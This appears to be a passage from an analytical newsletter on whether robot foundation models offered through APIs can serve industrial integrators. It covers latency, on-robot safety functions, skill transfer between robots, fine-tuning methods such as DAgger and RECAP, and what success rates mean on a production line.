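Packing jars from a tray is a suitable job because a jar that the robot misses will still be there a second later. Folding laundry and removing rough edges from a part are similar. Picking jars from a conveyor belt is harder. A model can allow for a belt that moves at a steady speed, but a sudden stop or a rolling jar causes trouble because the robot may not react for 0.7 seconds. In that time, a jar moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 21 centimetres.

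A server that responds twice a second is too slow to keep a walking robot balanced, or to control an arm pressing a lid onto a jar, which has to limit its force within milliseconds of contact. The remote model can still choose where to walk or which lid to pick up if a faster program on the robot controls balance and force. Black and colleagues did not include walking in their experiments on real robots, but they suggest it might benefit even more from their method.

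### When the connection fails

Physical Intelligence doesn't say how many of its early users had network problems, how long the interruptions lasted or what the robots did during them.

Irregular delays cause trouble even when the average delay is low. Real-time chunking has to predict how long the next reply will take, and PI's version uses the longest of the last ten delays as its estimate. If a reply takes longer than that, the robot has already moved past the part of the new chunk that matches the old one, and the arm may jerk when it switches. The longer delay then becomes the estimate for the next ten requests, so at two requests a second, a single network delay would make the robot react more slowly for about five seconds.

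Modal (2026), which hosts some of PI's models, describes how the two companies dealt with this. TCP, a standard method of sending data over the internet, delivers everything in order, so a robot would have to wait for a missing piece of old data before receiving anything newer. PI and Modal built a connection on QUIC, a newer method that avoids some of this waiting, and the robot keeps it open instead of starting a new one for each request. With this connection, the network added about 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than the 20 milliseconds each action lasts at 50 actions a second.

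Modal is describing its own product, and the figure depends on having servers close to the robots. PI can choose which region a model runs in. A customer in Switzerland whose requests went to California would have a longer delay, even with a good connection method. Many factories also have weak Wi-Fi, which neither company can fix remotely. The Singapore entrepreneur who spoke to 钛媒体 pointed out that the customer will have to pay for a reliable network as well as the API.

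When s = 25, the jam-factory robot has 40 actions left if the connection breaks completely just after a new chunk arrives, and 15 if it breaks just before the next one. That is enough for 0.3 to 0.8 seconds of movement, all based on an old picture.

After that, software on the robot has to take over. An arm that follows target positions can usually stop and keep holding the jar while the line waits. Stopping is less safe for a machine that needs to keep its balance or one that is pouring hot jam. When the connection returns, the software should discard any late replies and send a new picture, since somebody may have moved the jars. Li reports that Dexmal supplies a program for the robot, DexOS Lite, that carries out the chunks and retries failed requests.

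Engineers can often spot a failing connection before the robot stops. LiveKit, which sells software for sending robot data, recommends measuring the total time between the robot sending an observation and receiving an action, including the model's calculation. A simple network test leaves out most of that time. If the delay grows or becomes erratic, the robot could slow down, or finish with the jar it is holding and then pause.

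### What has to stay on the robot

The robot has to keep every function that protects people and equipment when no reply comes. These include the loops that hold the motors in position, the limits on force and speed, the emergency stop, and a timer that halts the arm when its actions run out. These protections mattered in PI's experiments when dangerous commands reached the robots and their arms shook, and a protective stop that did not depend on the model ended the run.

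In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Panasonic researcher Ando argues for making this a general principle. Ando wants to divide the work among the cloud, a nearby computer and the robot, according to how fast each decision must be made and which part has authority over safety. In the jam factory, the distant model could suggest moving the gripper to the box, but the robot's controller would block the movement if a person's hand was in the way. The controller would need sensors that can detect the hand without the model.

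The integrator has to design and test this local part or buy it with the arm. An API removes much of the work of training a model, but it adds a new way for the robot to fail, and somebody has to check what the robot does each time.

### Running the model on site

The alternative is to put a computer in the factory. Physical Intelligence did this for the experiments in its 2025 paper, using a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip, in the same building as the robots. The network added about 7 milliseconds of delay for the stationary robots and 21 for the mobile ones. *openpi*, the software for the company's downloadable models, lists the same chip as enough to run them and do a light form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning needs a data-centre chip with more than 70 gigabytes of memory.

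An on-site server keeps working when the factory's internet connection fails, and the videos can stay in the building. It does not remove the model's calculation time, which made up most of the delay in PI's tests, and somebody has to maintain the server. A server may be worthwhile for a plant with 20 robots, because they can share the hardware. An integrator with one robot at each of 20 small customers would have to install and maintain 20 computers, and could reasonably prefer the cloud.

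Engineers can also put the computer in the robot, so that running the model doesn't depend on a network. Modal says that PI has done this too, with a chip for each robot. Carr thinks that the main limit on such chips is memory bandwidth, the speed at which they can read the model's parameters. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a chip for robots, can read 273 gigabytes a second, so in theory it could run a 3-gigabyte model about 90 times a second, but a 30-gigabyte model only about nine times. Many models need several runs to produce one chunk. Between 2015 and 2026, the computing power of Nvidia's best robot chips grew about 2,070 times, but their memory bandwidth grew less than 11 times.

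Larger models therefore tend to be better suited to running on a server, whether in the building or far away. Heat, battery life and cost also limit what a robot can carry, as Li notes. A chip inside a robot sits unused while the robot is idle, whereas a data centre can use the same chip for another customer.

PI's API offers hosted inference, and the jam factory's choice may depend on whether customers can also run models fine-tuned through the API on their own servers, which is unclear. If they can't, a factory that must keep working without the internet would have to use one of PI's older downloadable models or another provider. Industrial customers in China already expect private or on-site versions, according to 钛媒体, and model companies there are waiting to see whether PI's service can meet that demand before they open their own.

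## Whether one model can control many kinds of robot

The jam-factory integrator can use PI's model only if it works on their robot, which may have longer arms, other grippers and differently placed cameras than the robots PI trained it on. That is premise 1 of the newsletter's argument. But "one model for many robots" can mean four things, and a provider doesn't need all of them.

| Claim | What the integrator has to record | What it means for an API |
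|---|---|---|
| One architecture, trained separately for each robot | A very large dataset from its own robot | Not enough to support one |
| One model, fine-tuned for each robot | Some demonstrations of the job on its own robot | Essential |
| Skills that move from one robot to another | Little or nothing, if another robot has already done the job | Makes the service cheaper to use |
| Control of an unseen robot with no examples | Nothing | Makes it cheaper still, and quick to try |

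An architecture is a model's design before any training. If robots could share only an architecture, PI would have no trained model to sell. It could still rent out computers and training software, but each customer would need an enormous dataset.

An API therefore depends on fine-tuning. After training on a few days of the customer's recordings, PI's model has to work better than a model trained on those recordings alone. If skills also transfer between robots, the integrator could record demonstrations on a light, cheap arm and then pack jars with a heavy industrial one. If the model can control a robot it wasn't trained on, the integrator can skip the recordings. PI could run a business without either ability, though it would probably have fewer customers.

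### Why skills should carry over, and what gets in the way

A model that has learned about an object from one robot shouldn't have to learn the same things again for the next. A jar, for example, weighs the same whichever robot picks it up, looks much the same to every camera, and will fall if any robot holds it too loosely.

*CLAP* (Shorinwa, 2026) applied the idea to models that predict how a scene will change when a robot moves in a certain way. Developers usually train such a model for a single robot, but Shorinwa trained CLAP on video of many robots and people, reasoning that the same physical laws apply to all of them. CLAP came close to the single-robot models or beat them, even on difficult test data. The main obstacle was that robots' commands come in very different formats, and videos of people contain no commands.

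Joint geometry is one reason the formats differ. One arm might reach a jar by bending its elbow 40 degrees, while a longer arm has to bend 70 degrees and turn its shoulder as well. Dream-1 avoids this by giving positions for the grippers and leaving the joint angles to other software. That may help less than expected, because *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared gripper positions with joint commands on PI's earlier models and found no clear difference in how well skills transferred to other robots. An arm that can't reach the jar from the side needs a different plan, whether the plan gives gripper positions or joint angles.

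Robots also differ in how often their controllers accept commands. PI's UR5e arms, an industrial model from Universal Robots, take 20 commands a second, and its other robots take 50. A chunk of 50 actions therefore lasts 2.5 seconds on a UR5e and one second on the others. The UR5e is also heavier, so it takes more force to start and stop.

The model judges where things are from the pictures, so camera position matters. If an engineer mounts the camera ten centimetres higher, the jar appears lower in the image although nobody has moved it. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on PI's models, includes cameras and their calibration among the things that vary with every robot, along with the format of its movements and the conventions for its gripper. Depth is a further problem. Models that learn from ordinary flat video can misjudge it, and the robot then reaches too far or not far enough, according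 to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*

Touch is harder to replace because π0.7 takes in camera images and joint positions, which give little indication of how hard a gripper is squeezing. A rubber fingertip also needs to squeeze with a different force from a steel one. Epoch AI describes a PI robot that used a key on a lockbox and on a door, a task the challenge's author considered extremely hard without force sensing. The robot was about five times slower than a person. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that PI had trained it on those two locks. PI did not show it opening any others.

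### Fine-tuning one model for each robot

In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on this data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the models individual laboratories had developed for their own robots.

Generalist's GEN-1 is a more demanding test, because its pretraining, the first and largest round of training, included no robot data. The pretraining data came from people who wore low-cost recording devices while they did millions of everyday activities. The model therefore had to learn both the robot and the task from the roughly one hour of robot data that followed. Generalist compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

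| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The version without pretraining, in which robots share only an architecture, succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the same design with pretraining. This is the most useful comparison here because GEN-1 also benefited from practice on the tasks, human guidance and better methods of running the model.

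Generalist also filmed GEN-1 packing more than 100 phones in a row without human help. This rules out a success rate anywhere near GEN-0's 62%, but it doesn't quite establish 99%, because a robot with a 3% chance of failure on each attempt would still pack 100 in a row about one time in 20.

The largest comparison comes from the Toyota Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, the institute compared a fine-tuned pretrained model with models trained for a single task each, in 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task. This is good evidence for starting from a shared model, although the study tested it across different tasks, not different kinds of robot.

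PI has tested whether data from other robots helps. Its π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time in a test outside its training conditions, according to *From π0 to π0.7*. Success fell to 49% when PI left out one set of training data from other kinds of robot, and to 31% when it instead left out recordings from robots without wheels in many different places. Variety of place may therefore matter more than variety of robot. One weakness of the experiment is that removing a category of data also leaves the model with less data overall.

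For π0.7, PI ran a version of this experiment that avoids the problem, though it varied the tasks and not the robots. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the most varied 20% of PI's robot data and another without a random 20%. On simple tasks that were new to both, the model trained without the most varied data did much worse. A provider with many different customers may therefore have a better model than a robot maker that records the same few jobs on its own machine, even if the robot maker has as many hours of data.

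### Moving a skill to a heavier arm

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could do a task on one robot when all the data for that task came from other robots. Much of PI's data comes from small robots with two light arms. The test robot had UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

| Task | Robots that supplied the data | Robot in the test | Result |
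|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small, two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two UR5e arms | Small, two arms | π0.5 did badly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a bag | Small, two arms | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the older models |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Mostly small, two arms | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 folded both |

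π0.7 adapted its movements to the UR5e arms instead of simply replaying the small robot's. People steering the small robot through the bagging task used one of its arms to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirts in. With a single UR5e arm, which was tall enough to reach over the bag, π0.7 dropped the shirts in from above. When folding, the small robots tilt their grippers to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better.

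PI also compared the model with people at folding T-shirts. It chose ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of steering robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice. The shirt started flat on the table. To count as a success, an attempt needed three folds, each within five inches of the right place, and a neat result.

The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%. On a score that gives credit for partly finished shirts, the operators led by more, with 90.9% against 85.6%. A success rate of 80.6% isn't possible with thirty attempts, so either that figure or the number of attempts must be slightly off.

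Ai and colleagues don't say how many attempts the robot made in their account of this comparison, so its success rate is hard to judge. If π0.7 folded eight shirts out of ten, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 44% to 97%. The human standard is also lower than it sounds. Anyone can fold a T-shirt by hand nearly every time, but these people were using an awkward machine for the first time and would probably have improved within an hour.

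π0.7 also had help from a second model, which generates pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later. For example, it might produce an image of the UR5e's gripper closed on the corner of the shirt, and π0.7 then chooses movements that would bring that about. The pictures improved the folding considerably, probably because they show how the job ought to look with the new arms.

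The pictures also make the service more expensive to run. The picture model uses four H100 chips for 1.25 seconds each time, and PI requests new pictures at least every four seconds. π0.7 needs a fifth H100. At the $3.95 an hour per chip that Modal charged in the summer, the five chips would cost nearly $20 an hour, although a provider could share the picture model's four chips among about three robots.

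PI had already trained π0.7 on data from the UR5e arms for other tasks, including the backpack and the food containers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a skill can move between robots the model knows, but little evidence that it can move to a robot the model has never controlled. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that PI's dataset is too large for them to be certain which tasks are new.

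They put success at 60% to 80% for tasks, or task-robot combinations, that the model has not trained on, and often above 90% for familiar ones. An integrator would still have to close that gap before the jam factory could use the robot. But starting at 80% could save a lot of recording, especially on heavy industrial arms, which are slow and hard to steer by hand.

### Changing the hand

Integrators often keep the same arm and change the tool on the end. A gripper that holds jars may be useless for bags of sugar. Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* describes GEN-1 using five-fingered hands, tongs, a whisk, a power screwdriver and other tools. Its training data includes about 9,000 hand and tool variations, many of them modified versions of Generalist's standard two-fingered gripper.

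To measure how different each tool was, Generalist divided the size of the change in the model's parameters during fine-tuning by the size of the original parameters. The result ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, and was higher for a power screwdriver than for tongs. Fine-tuning for a whisk changed the part of the model that processes images and other sensor data far more than fine-tuning for a peeler did, probably because the model has to detect the whisk's thin wires.

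This measure could help a provider decide which data to collect next. For example, if thin tools cause large changes, the provider can collect more data with them. The measure doesn't show whether the robot used the tool well, since a model can change a lot and still fail.

In another test, researchers replaced the tool while the robot was working, and the same model switched to a different way of moving and carried on. This would help integrators on lines where a robot has to change grippers between products. But Generalist published no success rates for any of these tools, so the demonstrations show that GEN-1 can use them but not how reliably.

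### Controlling a robot the model has never seen

Dream Labs' first model, DreamZero, still needed some data from each robot. The forerunner of Dream-1, it adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of play data, which are recordings of people moving the robot's arms through varied actions rather than repeating one job. According to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, it could then attempt tasks it had no examples of. Dream Labs says this used to take hundreds or thousands of hours of data from the robot being used.

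DreamZero also learned from video alone. With 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, its performance on unseen tasks rose by more than 42% in relative terms, which would, for example, raise a score of 40% to about 57%.

Dream-1 is meant to work without even the 30 minutes. Dream Labs shows it running on 27 simulated robots and a range of real ones, with no training data from any of them. The robots include the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot. Outside testers at 12 sites also tried the model on jobs such as stacking cups in Singapore and putting a cube in a container in Paris.

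These are impressive for a robot that has had no training, but Dream Labs chose which attempts to show. It posted up to five "picked rollouts" (full attempts, from start to finish) for each simulated robot. A robot that succeeded only one time in ten would produce about five good clips in 50 attempts. The clips therefore show that Dream-1 can control these robots, but not how often it succeeds. Dream Labs itself describes "early signs" that the model can generalize to new robots.

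The company has also published an average score of 59% per task. 吕 points out that this is a benchmark result, not a success rate in a real factory or home. The robot needs two arms, parallel grippers, one camera at its head and one on each wrist, so a customer may have to add cameras before starting.

These requirements make the zero-shot claim more believable, because the robots have the same number of arms, similar grippers and a similar set of cameras, and other software handles their joints. The model is left mostly with what the robots have in common. A zero-shot trial on the jam factory's two-armed robot would be well worth an afternoon.

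### Learning a task from one demonstration

In Generalist's physical prompting, the demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds goes into GEN-1.5's 30-second memory, alongside recent footage from the robot's cameras. Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet, and it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Dream-1 had the same score, but this is a coincidence because the tests were different.

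Generalist isn't sure why this works, because it did not train the model to do it. It may work because physical work is repetitive. Someone who tightens one screw usually tightens another, so a model that learns to predict what people do next gets a lot of practice at seeing an action once and continuing with a similar one.

Training on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, raised average success to 83% with ten small adjustments to the model's parameters. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of adjustments for a new task. The ten adjustments changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%, compared with the 2.5% to 11.4% that GEN-1 needed for new tools. The two models had different training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's parameters need to change much less for a new task with a familiar gripper than for a new tool.

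Generalist does not say how many attempts it made at each task. It says that the tasks are simple and that skills learned from a single demonstration break down more easily than those from fine-tuning. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, one of Generalist's investors, was cautiously optimistic. According to Li, Fan warned that the result depends on how close the test tasks are to the training data. If GEN-1.5's training data already included thousands of similar zips and wallets, one demonstration might only indicate which familiar task to do.

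That would be enough for some customers. The jam factory only needs its jars packed, so it doesn't matter whether the model is learning the job or recognizing it. The distinction matters more for unusual work, such as fitting a part that only one factory makes, because the model has no familiar task to recognize in the demonstration.

GEN-1.5 is mainly evidence about new tasks, and only slightly about new robots. The demonstrations usually come from a person holding a pair of grippers, so the model has to convert a human arm's movement into a robot's. It could sometimes also copy a person's bare hands, which is a larger step, but Generalist gives no success rate for those cases.

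### What outsiders have found

The figures for GEN-1, π0.7, Dream-1 and GEN-1.5 all come from the models' developers, who chose the tasks and robots and mostly scored the attempts themselves. The results may still be accurate, but developers tend to publish the tasks that went well.

Epoch AI was much more sceptical in its early 2026 review. It found that developers rarely demonstrated transfer, except in folding laundry and tidying, which PI's models had done in unfamiliar homes. It considered the lack of transfer the main obstacle to useful robots and advised readers not to assume transfer unless a test showed it. The review mostly covered transfer to new objects, rooms and tasks, and a new robot adds another change.

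The review predates π0.7, Dream-1 and GEN-1.5, and an assessment that included them would probably be more favorable. PI's shirt test in particular is the kind of explicit test that Epoch AI found missing. But more recent outside evidence shows that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved in November 2026, even though general language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

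NVIDIA still tells developers that a model trained on one robot needs fine-tuning before it can control a differently shaped one, and that transferring skills between robots with very different bodies is an open problem. It bases its newest robot model on DreamZero, so it has little reason to understate what the method can do.

A customer whose robot has two ordinary arms and simple grippers can therefore expect to be better off starting from a shared model than training its own from scratch. A customer with a five-fingered hand or a walking robot will probably have to record more data, and has no good way to estimate how much before trying.

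## Whether outside companies can make the robots reliable

After one round of fine-tuning, the jam-factory robot will probably pack some jars and drop others. Premise 2 of the newsletter's argument is that the integrator's engineers can then make the robot reliable enough for the factory without help from PI's staff.

### Deciding what to record next

PI's early partners recorded demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used the failures to decide what to record next. Deciding what to record next takes the most judgement. If the robot drops one jar in ten, most of another 100 smooth demonstrations would cover things it already does well, so the engineers first have to find out where the failures begin. If the gripper closes too high on short jars, they need demonstrations with short jars. If the robot can't carry on after a jar tips over, they need demonstrations that start with a jar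 on its side.

Li argues that advice to collect more data is of little use without this kind of diagnosis, which is why Dexmal's recording guide matters. Further training isn't certain to help either. In Dream Labs' simulated tests, fine-tuning made most but not all of the robots better at following instructions.

### Imitating demonstrations

The simplest training method is imitation. The model receives the camera images from an operator's demonstration and predicts the next movements. The training software compares these predictions with the operator's actual movements and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. This method treats every recorded movement as correct.

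*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. If the operator took 20 seconds to pack a jar, the robot will take about as long.

Mistakes also do more damage in longer jobs. Suppose a job has T steps, and at each step the model has a small probability ε of making a mistake it can't recover from, which spoils every later step. The expected number of spoiled steps is then about εT²/2. With ε = 0.1%, that is about 5 in a 100-step job and about 20 in a 200-step job, so doubling the length of the job quadruples the number of spoiled steps. If the model could always recover within a few steps, doubling the length would only double the number.

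Recordings of recoveries are therefore valuable. If an operator drops a jar while packing and picks it up again, the recording is a good demonstration of how to recover, even though it is a poor one of packing. According to Li, Jim Fan of Nvidia thinks an important reason GEN-1.5 recovers from its mistakes may be that its training data included people's slips and what they did next.

### Correcting the robot while it works

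DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects recoveries deliberately. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced the method in 2011. In the version that PI uses, an operator decides when to step in:

1. The robot works with its current model while an operator watches.
2. When the robot makes a mistake, or is about to, the operator takes control of the arms and puts it right.
3. The operator hands control back, and the software saves the correction.
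4. The engineers add the corrections to the earlier data, train the model again and return to step 1.

The new recordings start from positions the robot actually gets into, such as a gripper wedged between two jars. An operator demonstrating the job from the beginning would rarely end up there.

Corrections alone are not enough. Amin and colleagues found that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even expert operators don't correct it consistently. Corrections also do little for things like speed, because an operator has no obvious moment to step in when a robot is merely slow. PI therefore uses corrections mainly to remove large mistakes.

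### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. PI's version, RECAP, combines these attempts with demonstrations and corrections. It works in five steps:

1. The robot attempts the job many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The engineers train a second model, the value model, to look at the camera images and predict how many steps remain until the job is done. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
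3. The value model scores each part of every attempt by comparing the progress the robot made with the time it took.
4. The software labels movements "positive" if their score is above a threshold for that task and "negative" if it is below. It always labels human corrections positive.
5. The engineers train the robot's model on all the data, with the labels as part of its input. When the robot goes back to work, the software asks the model for positive movements.

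The score in step 3 is called the advantage. If the value model predicts R₁ remaining steps before a movement and R₂ after it, and the movement took N steps, then:

advantage = R₁ − R₂ − N

Suppose the value model predicts 200 remaining steps as the gripper approaches a jar. Fifty steps later, the gripper has lifted the jar and the prediction is 120. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the jar had slipped and rolled away, the prediction might have risen to 260, and the advantage would have been 200 − 260 − 50 = −110.

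The robot can therefore learn from a failed attempt without anyone working out which movement caused the failure. It can also become faster than its demonstrations, because quick movements get higher scores. Two established reinforcement-learning methods did much worse than RECAP when PI tried them on the same data.

Dexmal sells all three methods as part of its service. It suggests starting with imitation, using DAgger when the robot can do the basic job but keeps drifting off course, and RECAP for recurring failures. It is unclear whether PI's own API customers can use RECAP.

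### What the model companies achieved themselves

PI tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the most varied laundry. Including data from the robot's own attempts roughly halved the failure rate on varied laundry and espresso, and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

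These results are good for such awkward jobs, but a 90% success rate would still keep an attendant busy. PI allowed 200 seconds for each double espresso, so a robot that used all of that time would make 18 attempts an hour and fail almost twice.

RECAP also worked well for removing a single recurring error. PI chose a starting position from which the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This might be the paper's most useful result for an integrator whose robot is nearly good enough.

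But the method takes a lot of robot time. For the boxes, PI collected 960 attempts in each of two rounds, with an operator stepping in on 360 of them. Each attempt could last ten minutes, so a round could take up to 160 hours. An integrator with one robot and an eight-hour working day would need up to 20 days per round, and somebody to reset the cardboard and mark the results.

Throughput on the boxes also fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second. PI's researchers had enough robots and experience to carry on, but a small company whose robot had become slower after a month of work might well have given up.

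Later models may need less of this effort. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 matches specially fine-tuned models on a wide range of delicate tasks. Generalist's GEN-1 raised average success on simple tasks from 64% to 99%, and it folded boxes and packed phones about three times as fast as earlier systems. But Generalist's own staff did this work, so while the results are evidence that a robot can reach 99% on simple tasks, we can infer little about whether a customer could get it there.

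On a wider range of tasks, models are improving quickly from a low level. Playground tracks five robot benchmarks and measures the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by late November, though a factory would usually want a success rate far above 80%.

### What partners achieved with PI's help

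In February 2026, two companies, Weave and Ultra, described what PI's models had done for their robots at customers' sites. PI worked closely with both.

Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. Physical Intelligence published Weave's finding that one change reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. The chart of interventions goes up to 20 per full load of laundry, so there were at most 10 after the change. By the same reasoning, there were at most about 20 runs of missed grasps per load. Weave didn't publish how many loads it counted. If it was only one or two, luck could explain part of the difference.

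PI changed the model by adding Weave's data to its pretraining. An API customer can fine-tune a model but can't repeat its pretraining, so this improvement is poor evidence for premise 2. A customer would get the same benefit only if PI trained its next model on the customer's uploads, which some customers wouldn't allow.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", a term Ultra didn't define. In Weave's chart, autonomy means the share of total time the robot worked without help. By that definition, people would have controlled Ultra's robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If Ultra meant the share of items packed without help, a robot packing 150 items an hour would have needed help with about 43 items over the shift, or one every 11 minutes. Either result would be useful to a warehouse, but a remote worker could look after many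 more robots in the first case, if interruptions were few.

Ultra also reported higher throughput after PI added its data to the pretraining. The chart's scale runs from 125 to 175 items an hour, which makes differences look large. For example, an increase from 140 to 155 would double the bar's height, although the robot would be only 11% faster.

These robots did paid work for customers, so the results are more convincing than a laboratory demonstration. The results also show that a robot can be worth using before it is fully reliable if people can take over remotely. Ultra uses the data from these takeovers to improve later models.

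### What companies did alone

The early-access companies in October provide the only direct test of premise 2, because Physical Intelligence left them to improve their robots on their own.

The clearest case is Almond's robot, which scrapes the rough edges off spacers. PI's video shows it working at normal speed. Almond had four days, enough for only three or four rounds of fine-tuning if each run took about 24 hours, as in PI's own experiments with π0.5. The API's runs may be faster. A small team still got a robot to do a fiddly manufacturing job within a week, which would have been remarkable a few years ago.

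But Almond had advantages that the jam-factory integrator would lack. It designed the robot, makes the product the spacers go into, and works in the same building as both. Its engineers could change the gripper or the holder if the model performed poorly, and a robot failure didn't stop another company's production line. Several others in the group, including Chef Robotics and Argon Robotics, are also robotics companies. Ultra, also in the group, had already learned a good deal from working with PI's staff.

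PI didn't publish the group's success rates, how many hours the robots ran, how often people stepped in or how much data each company recorded. It also didn't report whether any company tried the API and gave up. The 14 companies in the post would be strong evidence if 15 had tried the API, but much weaker if 40 had.

Videos can't fill these gaps, because somebody may have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't do (Newman, 2026, *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*). RoboColosseum, a partnership with the AI platform Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 real robots and to publish every attempt, including the failures. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) predicts that records of failures will be more valuable than another leaderboard, because developers could use them to teach robots how to recover. If PI's customers published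 similar records, outsiders could judge premise 2 much better.

### What 99% means on a working line

Dexmal has published better figures than PI for a commercial job. It says robots that use its service place more than 1,200 parcels an hour on a conveyor, with an overall success rate above 99%. These figures support premise 2 only if the customer did the training, and it is unclear whether the customer or Dexmal's staff did it.

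A robot that handles 1,200 parcels an hour with a 99% success rate fails up to 12 times an hour, or once every five minutes. If each failure takes a person one minute to fix, the robot needs 12 minutes of that person's time every hour, so one person can look after at most five robots. In practice it would be fewer, since people take breaks and two robots sometimes fail at once.

If a robot handles n items an hour with success rate p, and each failure takes m minutes to fix, one person can cover at most 60 / (n × (1 − p) × m) robots. The table uses one minute per failure and compares a robot working at Dexmal's speed with one that handles 150 items an hour.

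| Success rate | Failures an hour at 1,200 items | Robots per person | Failures an hour at 150 items | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | Less than 1 | 15 | 4 |
| 99% | 12 | 5 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 50 | 0.15 | 400 |

Slow robots can therefore be useful at success rates that would be too low for a fast line. This favours jobs like those PI's partners chose, such as folding laundry and packing orders.

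The time it takes to fix each failure matters just as much. A remote operator might free a stuck parcel in 20 seconds, which would triple the number of robots one person could cover. A broken jar takes much longer, because somebody has to stop the line and find all the glass. The jam factory might therefore need a 99.9% success rate where a parcel company would accept 99%.

Jobs with several steps are harder still. If a job has ten steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Dexmal reports a 100% success rate in some tests of single steps at real sites, but a customer can't assume the same for a whole job.

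If the robot notices and fixes nine out of ten of its failures, each step eventually succeeds 99.9% of the time and the ten-step job succeeds 99% of the time, even though the robot initially makes as many mistakes as before. An integrator could therefore gain more from spending a week recording recoveries than from spending it trying to prevent every mistake.

### Finding out how reliable a robot is

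The better a robot gets, the longer it takes to measure its failures. Paxton (2026), who writes the newsletter It Can Think!, reports that Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna called evaluation "the bottleneck" for this reason.

An integrator that wants to be 95% confident of a success rate above 99% needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. After 50 such attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. Dexmal's parcel robots would make 300 attempts in 15 minutes, but 300 cardboard boxes at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

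Comparing two versions of a model takes even more testing. The integrator would need roughly 2,300 attempts with each version to tell a 98% success rate from a 99% one, even though the better version would need help only half as often. At 150 items an hour, that is about 15 hours of testing per version. The integrator would have to decide whether this was worthwhile each time PI released a new model.

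The API can't shorten this testing much, because the tests need the customer's robot and jars. PI could help by supplying good tools for logging attempts and sorting failures. A company with many robots on the same job would also get results sooner.

### Whether the customer has to become a roboticist

Benjie Holson, director of robotics at Robust.AI, argues in *The Mythical Non-Roboticist* that tools meant to let people without robotics skills program robots tend to fail. He says some of the difficulty of programming robots comes from the world, which robots sense and act on imperfectly. The rest is incidental, such as drivers that need an unusual version of Linux or log files that fill the robot's disk.

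A simple API can remove incidental difficulties, but Holson thinks it can't hide the difficulties of the physical world. A command such as "grasp_object" looks good in a demonstration but fails within about 15 minutes of real work, because it relies on several wrong assumptions about the user's objects. Users who keep trying to fix it end up becoming roboticists themselves. He adds that even the best experts struggle to make robots good enough to sell, so users can't give up performance for convenience.

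Dream Labs makes nearly the opposite claim, that customers with a suitable robot need no machine-learning expertise to use its API. They may not need it to get the robot to move, but they are more likely to need it to reach the 99% reliability that a packing line might require.

Part of Holson's objection doesn't apply to a fine-tuning API. A customer who wants a different grasp from the built-in one can record 50 examples of it, whereas the user of a fixed command has to work around the command. The customer doesn't necessarily lose performance either, because a shared model usually does better than one a small company could train alone. But when a model fails, an engineer can't read it to find out why, as they could with a conventional program, and can only guess at the cause and test the guess with more data.

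The service takes over the model work, but somebody still has to know the process, including which jars are slippery, which way the labels should face, and whether a dented lid is acceptable. Paxton (2026) explains in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that a demonstration shows such details exactly, while an instruction in words usually leaves them out. The best person to record the demonstrations may therefore be someone who has packed jars for ten years.

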